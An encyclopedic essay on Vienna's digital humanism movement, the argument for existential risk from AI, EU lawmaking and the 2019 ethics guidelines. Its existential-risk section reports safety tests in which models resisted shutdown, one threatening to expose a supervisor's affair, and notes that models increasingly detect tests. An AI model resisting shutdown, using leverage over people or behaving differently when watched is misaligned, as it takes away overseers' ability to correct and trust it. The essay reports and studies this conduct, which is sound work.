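# European digital humanism and the debate over existential risk from AI

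## Digital humanism, existential risk and how EU law is made

Digital humanism is the view that people should shape digital technology according to human values, rights and democratic decisions, rather than be shaped by it. It is also a movement of computer scientists, philosophers, social scientists and officials, centred in Vienna. The AI safety community consists of researchers, institutes, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and some think humanity might not survive it. Both groups want people to stay in control of technology, but they disagree about which dangers are real and which are urgent. This disagreement has had practical consequences in places including the European Union, which adopted a comprehensive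 law on AI in 2024.

### What digital humanists want

The Digital Humanism Initiative, a network at the technical university TU Wien, describes its subject as technology and policy based on human rights, democracy, inclusion and diversity. It grew out of the Vienna Manifesto of 2019. Not every digital humanist belongs to the network, and digital humanism still has no agreed definition. Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, came closest to defining it by sorting the movement's debates under five principles: digital technology changes people and their societies; it must protect people and the environment; it should strengthen democracy; people can shape it; and machines are not people. Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, is a fairly critical participant in the movement and concedes that it has offered few technical alternatives to the systems it objects to.

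Digital humanists' claim that people can shape technology is a response to the view, common in Silicon Valley, that competition makes each new product inevitable and societies can only adapt. The claim could support quite different conclusions about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One digital humanist might dismiss talk of approaching superintelligence as the same fatalism, while another might conclude that democracies are free to forbid anyone to build it.

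Digital humanism has little in common, apart from a similar name, with the digital humanities, in which historians, linguists and literary scholars use computers to study texts, images and archives.

AI ethics, the study of the moral problems that AI raises, is closer to digital humanism. Prem objects that it treats these problems one at a time. Cheap hardware made online platforms possible, and the platforms gathered enormous amounts of personal data. That data went into models that predict how people behave, and the firms that used those models for marketing and control became powerful themselves. An ethicist who checks the prediction models for bias addresses only one step in this process.

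Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds with technology, perhaps to the point of escaping death. In Prem's account, digital humanists reject the premise that people are deficient and need an upgrade. They also reject the kind of posthumanism that expects a super-AI to make human beings obsolete, which they find improbable and alien to their values. The AI safety community largely disagrees with the forecast that superhuman AI is improbable, but people who fear extinction share the value judgement that human obsolescence would be bad.

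### The argument for existential risk

The most widely used definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. As quoted by Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, it covers the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development", so permanent subjection could also count. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, explain that Bostrom distinguishes such risks from lesser catastrophes by scope and severity. A pandemic may reach every country and still leave later generations able to recover, whereas an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs may leave no later generations.

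The basic argument that AI poses a risk of this kind has four steps:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability.
2. Its aims may differ from ours.
3. It may resist correction.
4. The result may be irreversible.

For the claim about ability, Häggström (2024) argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that it would be bizarre if evolution, a crude process of trial and error, had found the best possible design when it produced the human brain. He adds that engineers can imitate both the process and the brain. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer successor. Vold and Harris collect doubts about this spiral. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, once speculated that all intelligence may run into a wall of complexity,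 and the philosopher David Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the possible obstacles. The argument requires only that machines get well ahead of people, whether or not they do so through such a spiral.

In the second step, an "aim" is whatever a system's behaviour steers towards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence; the standard example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people for paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, since nothing guarantees that the machine would share this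 human judgement. His reply seems right, but it shows only that dangerous aims are possible. Häggström also points out that very few conceivable goals give priority to human welfare. But developers do not pick goals at random from all conceivable ones, so this tells us less than it appears to about the systems they will train.

Experiments now inform the argument about whether AI systems would resist correction. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that, whatever its final goal, a system will usually have a better chance of reaching it if it keeps running, gains resources and keeps that goal unchanged. A capable system might even behave well only as long as people could stop it. Thorstad describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails suggesting that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair. In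 another test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5. Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs, and the rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

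Thorstad thinks these results prove much less than people have taken from them. Nothing in the mathematics test could cause serious harm, and the cases of persistent resistance came mostly from one model. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad also argues that a system may have many goals, some of them concerning human welfare, and that a catastrophe would wreck most of them. A system would therefore not necessarily try to survive even if that meant a catastrophe, just because survival helps with one goal. These are good reasons not to treat the experiments as a preview of disaster, but they are less reassuring about testing itself. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, which makes good behaviour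 in a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

The final step, irreversibility, depends on power, because people could not correct the mistake and try again if a system gained enough of it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that shutdown resistance answers the objection that people could switch off a machine that was trying to disempower them, but gives no reason to think that a machine would try. That requires a further argument that the system would pursue its goals, or keep its options open, even if the result were catastrophic for everyone else. Vold and Harris set out the whole case in numbered premises and conclude only that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity's existence, without attaching a probability. They also discuss routes that need no disobedient machine, such as an arms race between states or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

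### The AI safety community and its disagreements

Vold and Harris trace worries about machines taking over to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing in 1951, and note that academics paid the idea little attention until the 2010s. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) became the standard books. Many of the researchers came from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and from its offshoot longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations. Häggström, who belongs to the AI safety side, still accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public, because there is no need to appeal to distant generations if AI might kill people now alive.

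ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and two open letters the following spring brought the subject to a mass audience. Governments discussed it at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, which led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio chairs the report, which draws on more than 100 experts. AI companies also employ safety researchers. This is awkward for the community because, as Häggström observes, the heads of the leading laboratories endorse its concerns and race ahead anyway.

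AI safety and AI ethics differ mainly in emphasis. Häggström describes AI ethics as dealing with the harms of present systems, such as bias, deepfakes, invasions of privacy and energy use, and AI safety as concentrating on systems capable enough to compete with humanity for control. People used to call these near-term and long-term concerns, but Häggström would drop the labels because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years. The two fields also overlap in practice. If a company cannot stop its chatbot from producing racist abuse, it has an ethical problem and does not fully control its system. Digital humanists mostly work on the subjects that Häggström assigns to AI ethics, with a stronger interest in law, monopoly and democratic power.

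Estimates of the danger vary widely, both within the AI safety community and among AI researchers generally. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event in the paper's title averaged 50.5% before the discussion began. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates, including 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and 20% from Bengio. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts the estimate of Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, at effectively zero.

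Averaging these numbers would be a mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many of the experts give no time limit, and that some mean extinction while others include permanent disempowerment. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found that many AI experts, however skilled in machine learning, knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the disagreement, but it does not show who is right.

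The progress of 2026 has not settled the matter either. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December those figures are out of date, and the strongest agents take on much longer work. Faster progress bears directly on the first step of the argument and only indirectly on the other three. According to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control still vary widely.

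Some people also contribute to both communities. Russell, a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, wrote a chapter on control for a book by digital humanists. Neither community has a body that can commit all its members, so a statement from the Digital Humanism Initiative does not bind every digital humanist, and an open letter on extinction does not represent the views of every safety researcher, let alone LeCun's side of the argument. A professor who calls the fear of extinction absurd, or who calls for a ban on superintelligence, is expressing a personal opinion.

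### How the EU makes and applies a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally drafts the proposal for an EU law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must then agree on the same text. Each examines the proposal and may amend it in up to three rounds, called "readings". According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85% of laws pass at the end of the first reading or the beginning of the second.

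They pass so early because negotiators have usually settled the text beforehand in trilogues, closed meetings between representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission. According to Del Monte's *Understanding trilogue* (2025), the EU treaties do not mention these meetings, which developed in the 1990s to save time. The rapporteur, the member of Parliament in charge of the file, leads Parliament's team, and the country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments. They work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Between 2019 and 2024 Parliament dealt with 415 proposals, 118 of them without a trilogue, and the rest took 973 meetings, or roughly three each. Parliament and Council must still formally approve the result, but an amendment at that stage would reopen the whole deal. The most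 important bargaining therefore happens in meetings that outsiders cannot easily follow, and the EU's Court of Justice has criticised the lack of transparency.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, went from proposal to entry into force in about eight months. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May 2026 after failing to in April. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions on 16 June. After the Council's approval, the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

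A law as general as the AI Act leaves much to later documents, which differ in legal force. The Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets a law. Ethics guidelines, such as those its High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote in 2019, are non-binding advice from appointed experts. Companies, independent experts and other interested parties help draw up codes of practice under the AI Act, which are voluntary. A company that signs a code can use it to help show that it complies with the law, while one that declines must show compliance in some other way.

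The Commission can also make binding rules where a law gives it the power. It can use delegated acts to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. The Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts* states that delegated acts take effect only if neither Parliament nor Council objects. Implementing acts set out how a law applies across the Union but cannot change the law itself. Committees of national experts review draft implementing acts, but Parliament and Council cannot block them.

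The member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act. National authorities police most AI systems (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming these authorities, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. The Commission alone, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and underlie today's chatbots and agents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the providers of these models, obtain access to the models for evaluation, require providers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

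## The Vienna Manifesto of 2019 and the institutions built on it

Digital humanism in Vienna began partly as city policy. In 2018 the city wanted a strategy for its digital transformation and commissioned a study of the people and organisations that might contribute to one. Four researchers, Mayer, Stampfer, Strassnig and Zingerle, interviewed experts, followed local groups and mapped fields from data science and surveillance studies to digital literacy. According to *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020), the administration wanted an approach that was less technocratic than the usual plans and in keeping with the city's humanistic tradition. The concerns behind the study included monopolies over data and services, secretive companies that know everything about their users, polarisation on social media, government surveillance, and leaving responsibility to automated systems.

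The manifesto repeated most of these concerns, and two of the researchers, Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig, helped write it. Both worked for the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), which later became the movement's main source of research money.

TU Wien's computer scientists held the founding workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019, with support from WWTF and Vienna's department for economic affairs. More than 100 people came from universities, government, industry and civil society to hear twelve invited speakers. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*, someone proposed a manifesto in the closing session, and the participants finished the text online over the following weeks. They published it in May.

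The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) lists 32 authors, eight of them from TU Wien. Hannes Werthner, a computer scientist there who initiated the project, is listed first. Other prominent authors are the computer scientists Edward Lee of Berkeley, Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Carlo Ghezzi of the Politecnico di Milano, and Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council. More than 1,000 people and organisations have since signed the manifesto. Anyone can sign on the website, so the number of signatures doesn't measure how widely experts agree with it.

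Prem dates the use of "digital humanism" as the movement's name to May 2019, but notes that Milad Doueihi had written about a *humanisme numérique* in 2011 and that Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts had put "digital humanism" in the title of a 2017 exhibition.

### The eleven principles

The manifesto opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the founder of the Web, that "the system is failing." Werthner and his co-authors then list the problems they see (monopolies, extremism, filter bubbles, loss of privacy and surveillance) and set out eleven principles.

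Two of these concern democracy directly: designers should make digital technologies that promote democracy and inclusion, and privacy and freedom of speech are essential to democracy. The manifesto has no rule for when these values conflict, such as when a platform has to decide whether to remove abuse. Prem takes a stricter view of privacy than most data protection law does. He treats privacy as a part of human dignity that people cannot sign away in a contract, so paying them for their data often fails to address the problem.

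The next two principles call for regulation. Laws based on broad public debate should ensure that software is accurate, fair, accountable and transparent. Regulators should also act against technology monopolies and restore competition, because governments "should not leave all decisions to markets". Prem reports that digital humanists have since discussed a complication for competition policy. The sociologist Philipp Staab argues that companies such as Apple and Amazon are more like owners of markets than monopolists, because they decide who may sell in their stores, at what commission and with what information. A competition authority that looks mainly at consumer prices would miss much of that power.

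Buongiorno and Chiaramonte (2024), in *Do we really need a “Digital Humanism”?*, object that a remedy of more competition belongs to the same neoliberal thinking that produced the problem. The demand is also hard to reconcile with the AI safety community's fear that rival laboratories are racing each other towards dangerous systems, which more rivals would not ease. A monopoly is bad for democracy, but it has no competitors to race against. The manifesto's demand was aimed at search engines and social networks, where this trade-off hardly arises.

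Six of the remaining seven principles are about researchers, practitioners and education:

- Computer scientists must work with the social sciences and humanities.
- Universities have a special responsibility as places of critical thought.
- Researchers in universities and in industry must engage openly with society and reflect on their own methods.
- Practitioners share responsibility for what their technology does, and none of it is neutral.
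- New curricula should combine the humanities, the social sciences and engineering.
- Children should learn about computing and its effects on society as early as possible.

The Vienna Manifesto was written mostly by professors, which helps explain why more than half of its principles concern research and teaching. These were also the easiest demands for its writers to carry out themselves, and nearly all the institutions they later built do research or teach.

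### Keeping decisions with people

The remaining principle, the most directly relevant to the control of AI, is that people must continue to make any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights. They must be responsible and accountable for those decisions, and automated systems "should only support human decision making, not replace it".

The first of these requirements is broad, since decisions about loans, visas, deleted posts and places in a hospital queue can all affect somebody's rights. The last is not limited to decisions that affect rights, so taken literally it would stop a spam filter from discarding a message without permission. Werthner and his co-authors presumably meant the same limit to apply throughout. They also wrote that humans must "continue" to make these decisions, although large platforms were already removing and ranking posts automatically in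 2019.

The principle is harder to apply to self-driving cars. In *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, a summer-school lecture of July 2026, Prem distinguished software that classifies and predicts to support a decision from systems that act on their own, such as autonomous cars and robots. The principle fits the supporting software well, but a car that detects a pedestrian cannot wait for someone to approve its braking, although a life is at stake. One could answer that people make the decision earlier, when legislators and engineers set the rules for the car. However, Prem's slides quote a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that a choice between one human life and another depends too much on the particular situation to be standardised. If the commission was right, rules set in advance do not fully replace a human decision.

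Prem also discusses rental scooters that recognise when they are on a pavement and can control the rider's speed. Such a scooter enforces a rule rather than supporting a decision. Prem summarises digital humanism as "human autonomy + democracy", which seems to allow the scooter if a city council chose the rule and forbid it if the rental company did. This distinction is sensible, but the manifesto does not make it.

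Much depends on what counts as support. An official who has two minutes for each file and accepts every recommendation on the screen still formally makes the decision. The principle does not require the official to understand the recommendation, have time to question it, or be able to reject it without getting into trouble. Accountability does not solve the problem, because it only determines who is blamed afterwards, and that person may have had little real influence.

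The manifesto contains no argument for why humans should decide. Enrico Nardelli, a co-author, supplied one later. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte report that he wants machines to remain "powerful personal assistants" while people take the final decisions, especially those that affect others. He points out that living beings do not divide into hardware and software as computers do, but this difference does not show that machines decide worse. Dignity, on which Prem relies, seems a stronger basis, because arguments that rely on human accuracy weaken as models improve. Prem mentions proposals for a human right to a human decision, which would still hold if the machine were more accurate.

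The principle would block one route to a loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another because the machine is faster and cheaper. It would do little against a system that resists correction, since such a system would act without permission. It might also fail against a system that only gives advice, because a system far more capable than the person it advises can steer the decision that person formally makes. Werthner and his co-authors assume that a machine will keep to the supporting role people give it, while AI safety researchers want to know how to make sure that it does. The two concerns complement each other, since a rule about who may decide has little effect if nobody can enforce it.

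### Very capable machines in the manifesto

The Vienna Manifesto calls the automation of human thinking revolutionary and says that machines already surpass people at many tasks in speed, precision "and even analytic deduction". It concludes that the time is right to combine humanistic ideals with critical thinking about technological progress. It thus accepts a modest version of the first step in the argument for existential risk, that AI may exceed human ability, but none of the other steps.

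The Vienna Manifesto does not use the terms "extinction", "superintelligence" or "loss of control". The dangers it lists come mostly from companies and states that misuse technology, or from a public debate that technology has damaged, and it never presents the machine itself as the adversary.

The manifesto's omission of existential risk is easy to overinterpret. The text is only two or three pages long and predates ChatGPT by three and a half years. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been in print for five years, and the computer scientists at Berkeley and Rice who helped write the manifesto can hardly have missed the debate. It is unclear from the text whether the subject was considered and dropped or never considered at all.

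In January 2024 Prem published an overview of twenty current topics in digital humanism, ranging from the automation of work to geopolitics. Catastrophic risk from AI is not among them, even though the Digital Humanism Initiative had taken a public position on it in 2023.

The Initiative's lecture series has been more open to existential risk, a topic that reached Vienna mainly through guests. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights*, Stuart Russell spoke in September 2020 on "How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence!", and he later discussed the manifesto in a chapter on control. In February 2022 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained why AI had proved harder to build than many people expected. A month later Benjamin Gregg discussed how AI might one day threaten human political capacity.

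The founders disagreed about how much control people have over technology in general. In an essay called "Are We Losing Control?", Lee answered, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee thinks technology evolves together with its users, so no engineer or government directs it, though people can nudge it as a tug nudges a supertanker. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte find this hard to reconcile with a manifesto that calls for effective laws. Prem thinks Lee's view is compatible with the claim that people can shape technology, since they can have some control without having full control. He cites Lee's own comparison with nature: farmers and breeders do not fully control how it evolves, but they have changed many plants and animals. The comparison works for technology as a whole, which was Lee's subject, but is of little help in thinking about a single machine that people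 can no longer switch off.

By 2024 the vocabulary of digital humanists had moved closer to that of AI safety. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, in an article that barnoldlaw's *Digital Humanism* (2023) excerpts at length, divides digital humanism into six components. Two of these are that humans should keep control of digital technology, including AI that many see as at risk of getting out of control, and that developers should align technology with human values. The similarity is partly verbal, because Coeckelbergh is writing about control that people lose when automation takes over their tasks, and about building values such as dignity and fairness into a product from the start. AI safety researchers use "alignment" for the more basic problem of getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intended at all.

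### Grants, lectures and a research centre

The City of Vienna opened its first call for research projects on digital humanism in May 2019, the month of the manifesto. *Vienna Positions Itself as Centre for Digital Humanism* (Vitt, 2019) reports that 73 teams applied and nine shared €320,000. One grant went to Werthner for a "DigHumHub" that would organise talks and workshops, and another to a project led by Julia Neidhardt, also a manifesto author, to measure how strongly online media polarise feelings about public figures. The city planned to spend at least €500,000 on a second call in 2020.

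The larger grants came through WWTF. Its 2020 call offered at least €2 million, in grants of €200,000 to €400,000, to teams that combined computer science with the humanities or social sciences. For the next call, WWTF's *Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie 2023* records 60 short proposals, 21 full ones and six winners, who shared €3.5 million in June 2024. BOKU's *Cutting-edge interdisciplinary research project between ICT and social sciences/humanities* describes a further call that offers up to €700,000 a project.

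The Initiative meanwhile built a public programme. Its online lectures began in June 2020 with Vardi on the lessons of Covid-19 and were still running in 2026. Speakers have included the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, the writer Cory Doctorow and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Two open-access books, *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2021) and *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2023), together passed a million downloads by October 2024. The Initiative has held summer schools every year since 2022, with an additional one in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2025. In May 2023 TU Wien inaugurated the first UNESCO chair on digital humanism, which Neidhardt co-holds.

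The Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna runs a fellowship programme with Werthner, funded by the federal ministry then responsible for climate and innovation (IWM 2021). Werthner gave the opening lecture in March 2022. Each semester the programme hosts one senior fellow for a month and two junior fellows for three months, according to the scholarship site HeySuccess. The junior fellows receive up to €3,300 a month (House of Europe, *Digital Humanism Fellowship*).

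TU Wien, the University of Vienna and the Vienna University of Economics and Business have run a joint doctoral college since October 2024. According to TU Wien's *Interdisciplinary training of doctoral students for a better digital future*, the college has a budget of €3.2 million, of which the city and WWTF provide €1.8 million, and the money will support ten doctoral students directly. The WWTF grant runs until September 2029.

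Politicians outside Vienna also took up the idea. Prem notes that Austria's 2020 coalition agreement mentioned digital humanism and that the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed a declaration on it in June 2021. The EU included a call for proposals on the subject in its research programme for 2023–24, with a budget of €1.5 million, according to DevelopmentAid's *Digital Humanism*. The call led to the European Digital Humanism Initiative (EUDHIT), which runs from May 2025 to October 2027. Prem coordinates it through his firm, eutema. Its partners include the International Labour Organization and research organisations in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Italy and Slovakia.

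On 24 June 2026, at a conference in Vienna, the city and its partners announced the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, a permanent home for this work. Its backers are the science ministry, the city, the three universities of the doctoral college and the Central European University. Peter Knees, a computer scientist at TU Wien and another manifesto author, will direct it. According to APA-OTS's *Neues Center for Digital Humanism Vienna stärkt Wien als internationale Hauptstadt* (2026), the centre will coordinate large research projects, advise politicians and officials, and work with similar groups abroad. The researchers will stay at their universities. The city promised a substantial contribution to setting up and running the centre but announced no figure.

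### What the funders want

The two completed WWTF calls and the grant for the doctoral college add up to at least €7.3 million, a large sum for a young field in one city but very small by the standards of AI development. None of the funders named here is a technology company, and the 2020 call excluded industry partners from funding. Digital humanists can therefore criticise large technology companies without risking their grants, which is harder for safety researchers who work for those companies.

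Public funding for digital humanism is partly meant to promote Vienna. WWTF's *Digital Humanism* (2020), which announced the first call, includes "positioning Vienna" in what it means to work on digital humanism, and allows teams to spend at most 20% of a grant elsewhere. In 2026 Veronica Kaup-Hasler, the city councillor for culture and science, called Vienna the international capital of digital humanism and said that digitalisation must not be left to the free market. The city helped pay for the 2020 call, but an international jury chose the projects without the city's involvement, as WWTF told applicants.

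WWTF also asked for work that was "constructive and inventive rather than expressing fundamental critique only". The word "only" leaves room for radical criticism that ends in a proposal, but an applicant who thinks a technology should not exist would do well to propose something constructive too. The preference seems to suit the researchers. Jan Maly, whose project on algorithms for participatory budgeting won money in the 2023 call, calls digital humanism "an optimistic approach" in WU's *Our goal is to grow a community of digital humanists*.

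WWTF's 2020 call suggests that the funders did not keep existential risk off the agenda. WWTF deliberately published no list of topics and encouraged risky proposals, so a computer scientist and a philosopher could have applied with a project on loss of control. But the examples in the call were ethics, regulation, sustainability, privacy, gender, responsibility, diversity and fairness, and applicants tend to read examples as hints. The IWM likewise expects its junior fellows to study how digitalisation affects society, the economy and geopolitics. This focus more likely arose because people who already worked on platforms and democracy wrote the calls, and people with the same interests answered them.

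The EU project has a more commercial focus. According to the EU's research database CORDIS, it aims to help industry with frameworks, standards and tools, steer investment towards suitable technologies and measure progress with indicators. Prem warned in 2024 that companies were adopting digital humanism but reinterpreting it as user-friendly design and inclusivity, and that they found its demand for limits on their power harder to accept. Because the project needs companies as partners, it will have to resist the same reinterpretation.

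By 2026 the emphasis had shifted again, to Europe's dependence on foreign technology. APA-OTS's *Digitaler Humanismus gibt Orientierung für Europas digitale Zukunft* (2026) presents the new centre as a future European counter-voice in a period of rapid AI progress and concentrated power. The keynote speaker, Rumman Chowdhury, led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team until Elon Musk bought the company. She told reporters that AI is neither a black box nor a force of nature but code, which people write and can therefore check and correct. Her answer to fatalism is in the spirit of the manifesto, but it oversimplifies current AI. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but the model's behaviour comes from the training, and nobody can work it out by reading code line by line. The AI safety community doubts that people will always be able to correct such systems.

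### The charge of vagueness

The most common complaint about digital humanism is that nobody can say exactly what it requires. Prem, who is sympathetic to it, concedes that engineers cannot yet use it as a guideline for building systems, but thinks it may be better at setting limits and informing the public. *The Dialectics of Digital Humanism* (2025), a call for papers in the philosophy journal *Humana.Mente*, traces the difficulty to humanism itself. Since the Enlightenment, people have used the concept both to justify oppression and to extend moral concern to those it had excluded, and the call finds both illiberal and progressive tendencies in digital humanism.

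Digital humanists have two replies, and the practical one is to produce the missing instruments. EUDHIT's planned or finished outputs include indicators for states and organisations, an investment framework, a collection of company success stories and a review of gaps in EU policy. These would make it easier to tell a digital humanist company from one that only uses the name, provided that the indicators cover market power as well as the quality of the interface.

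Prem also replies that some openness is right. In his 2026 lecture he argued that ethics helps people see what their choices imply but does not lead to one correct design, so democratic societies should keep debating and revising their technology. This is convincing for a school's software or a city's scooters, which people can try and then change if they dislike them. It is much less convincing for mistakes that cannot be undone, which are what the argument for existential risk is about.

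### The posthumanist objection

A more philosophical criticism, from critics who call themselves posthumanists, is that digital humanism puts human beings too much at the centre. They question the old humanist picture of man as the measure of all things, which has often meant a white European man, and want to give more weight to animals, the environment and the technology people live with. They do not look forward to a super-AI that makes people obsolete.

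Buongiorno and Chiaramonte attack the manifesto's assumptions that humanity is one group with one set of universal values, and that humans stand above machines and, by implication, above the rest of the living world. They doubt that control from above suits a world of interconnected systems that partly escape it anyway. They turn instead to the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who wrote that an object begins a "free adventure" once it leaves its maker's hands. This opens up new possibilities, but it may also alienate people from their own work. Because it can do both, Buongiorno and Chiaramonte conclude that the issue is no longer "one of control but rather one of coexistence". On legal responsibility, they use an example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. In the debate over whether guns kill or are neutral tools in the hands of people who kill, Latour argues that a person holding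 a gun is a new combination, with possible aims that neither the person nor the gun had before, so anyone assigning responsibility should look at the combination.

Giovanni Adorni, a computer scientist at the University of Genoa, makes a related point about education. Adorni and Bellini (2025), in *Towards a Manifesto for Cyber Humanities*, proposed rebuilding the humanities for the digital age on foundations that include digital humanism. Later that year Adorni (2025), in *Cyber Humanism in Education*, complained that digital humanists still separate people from technology, treating people as subjects to protect and technology as an outside force to control. In his account, schools that think this way concentrate on preventing plagiarism, bias and surveillance, and overlook how AI changes what it means to read, write or solve a problem. Adorni wants teachers and students to act as "algorithmic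 citizens" with a say in how their institutions choose and govern AI. Digital humanists seem to have little reason to object, since the Vienna Manifesto also demands broad participation.

Coeckelbergh, who calls himself a critical friend of the movement, sees its definition of the human as its weak point. He says digital humanists define people negatively, as not being machines, robots or artificial intelligences. He traces this habit to Descartes and recommends a more posthumanist and more political digital humanism.

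In the movement's defence, *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* states that digital humanism has no colonial mission and criticises the colonial tendencies of today's digital technologies. Prem goes further and calls digital humanism a kind of critical posthumanism. He points to its criticism of individualism in computer science, its work on colonialism and the under-representation of women online, and its growing concern with the environment. He also suggests basing it on *humanitas*, meaning kindness and care, so that it no longer depends on a list of features that only humans have. In the 2026 lecture he argued that people depend on each other because they are fragile, and that technology should protect them as they are.

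These answers deal well with the charge of arrogance towards other people and nature, but less well with Adorni's charge, because the manifesto is inconsistent on the point. It describes a "co-evolution of technology and humankind", in which each changes the other, and a few paragraphs later demands that people shape technology "instead of allowing technologies to shape humans". These positions cannot both be fully right. Prem acknowledges the related paradox that computer science rests on a model that can represent living beings and machines in the same terms, while humanism reserves a special place for people.

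On control, however, the digital humanists have the stronger argument. Buongiorno and Chiaramonte consider human supervision necessary, partly so that people cannot escape responsibility for what they build and partly because machines still need humans to program them and interpret their data. The second reason is weaker now than it was in 2024. If it stops being true, coexistence means living alongside systems that people may be unable to correct, which is close to what the AI safety community fears. Although they disagree about extinction, that community and the digital humanists agree that people should not give up control.

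## The long-term risks removed from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines

On 8 April 2019, three days after the founding workshop in Vienna ended, a group of advisers to the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. The first of the guidelines' seven requirements was "human agency and oversight". The advisers had argued until the last hour of their last meeting about whether to warn of machines that might one day escape human control, and they settled on a few vague sentences and a footnote.

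The Commission had set up this High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who develop or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the 52 members had six months to produce a draft and three more to finish it, which some of them heavily criticised. They were to agree by consensus and vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead.

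### The members

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities in the Expert Group. According to the slides he showed at the European Parliament in March 2019, 23 members came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and only four members were philosophers. In *No red lines*, a report that the watchdog AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta count the lobbying associations with the companies and get 26, half the group.

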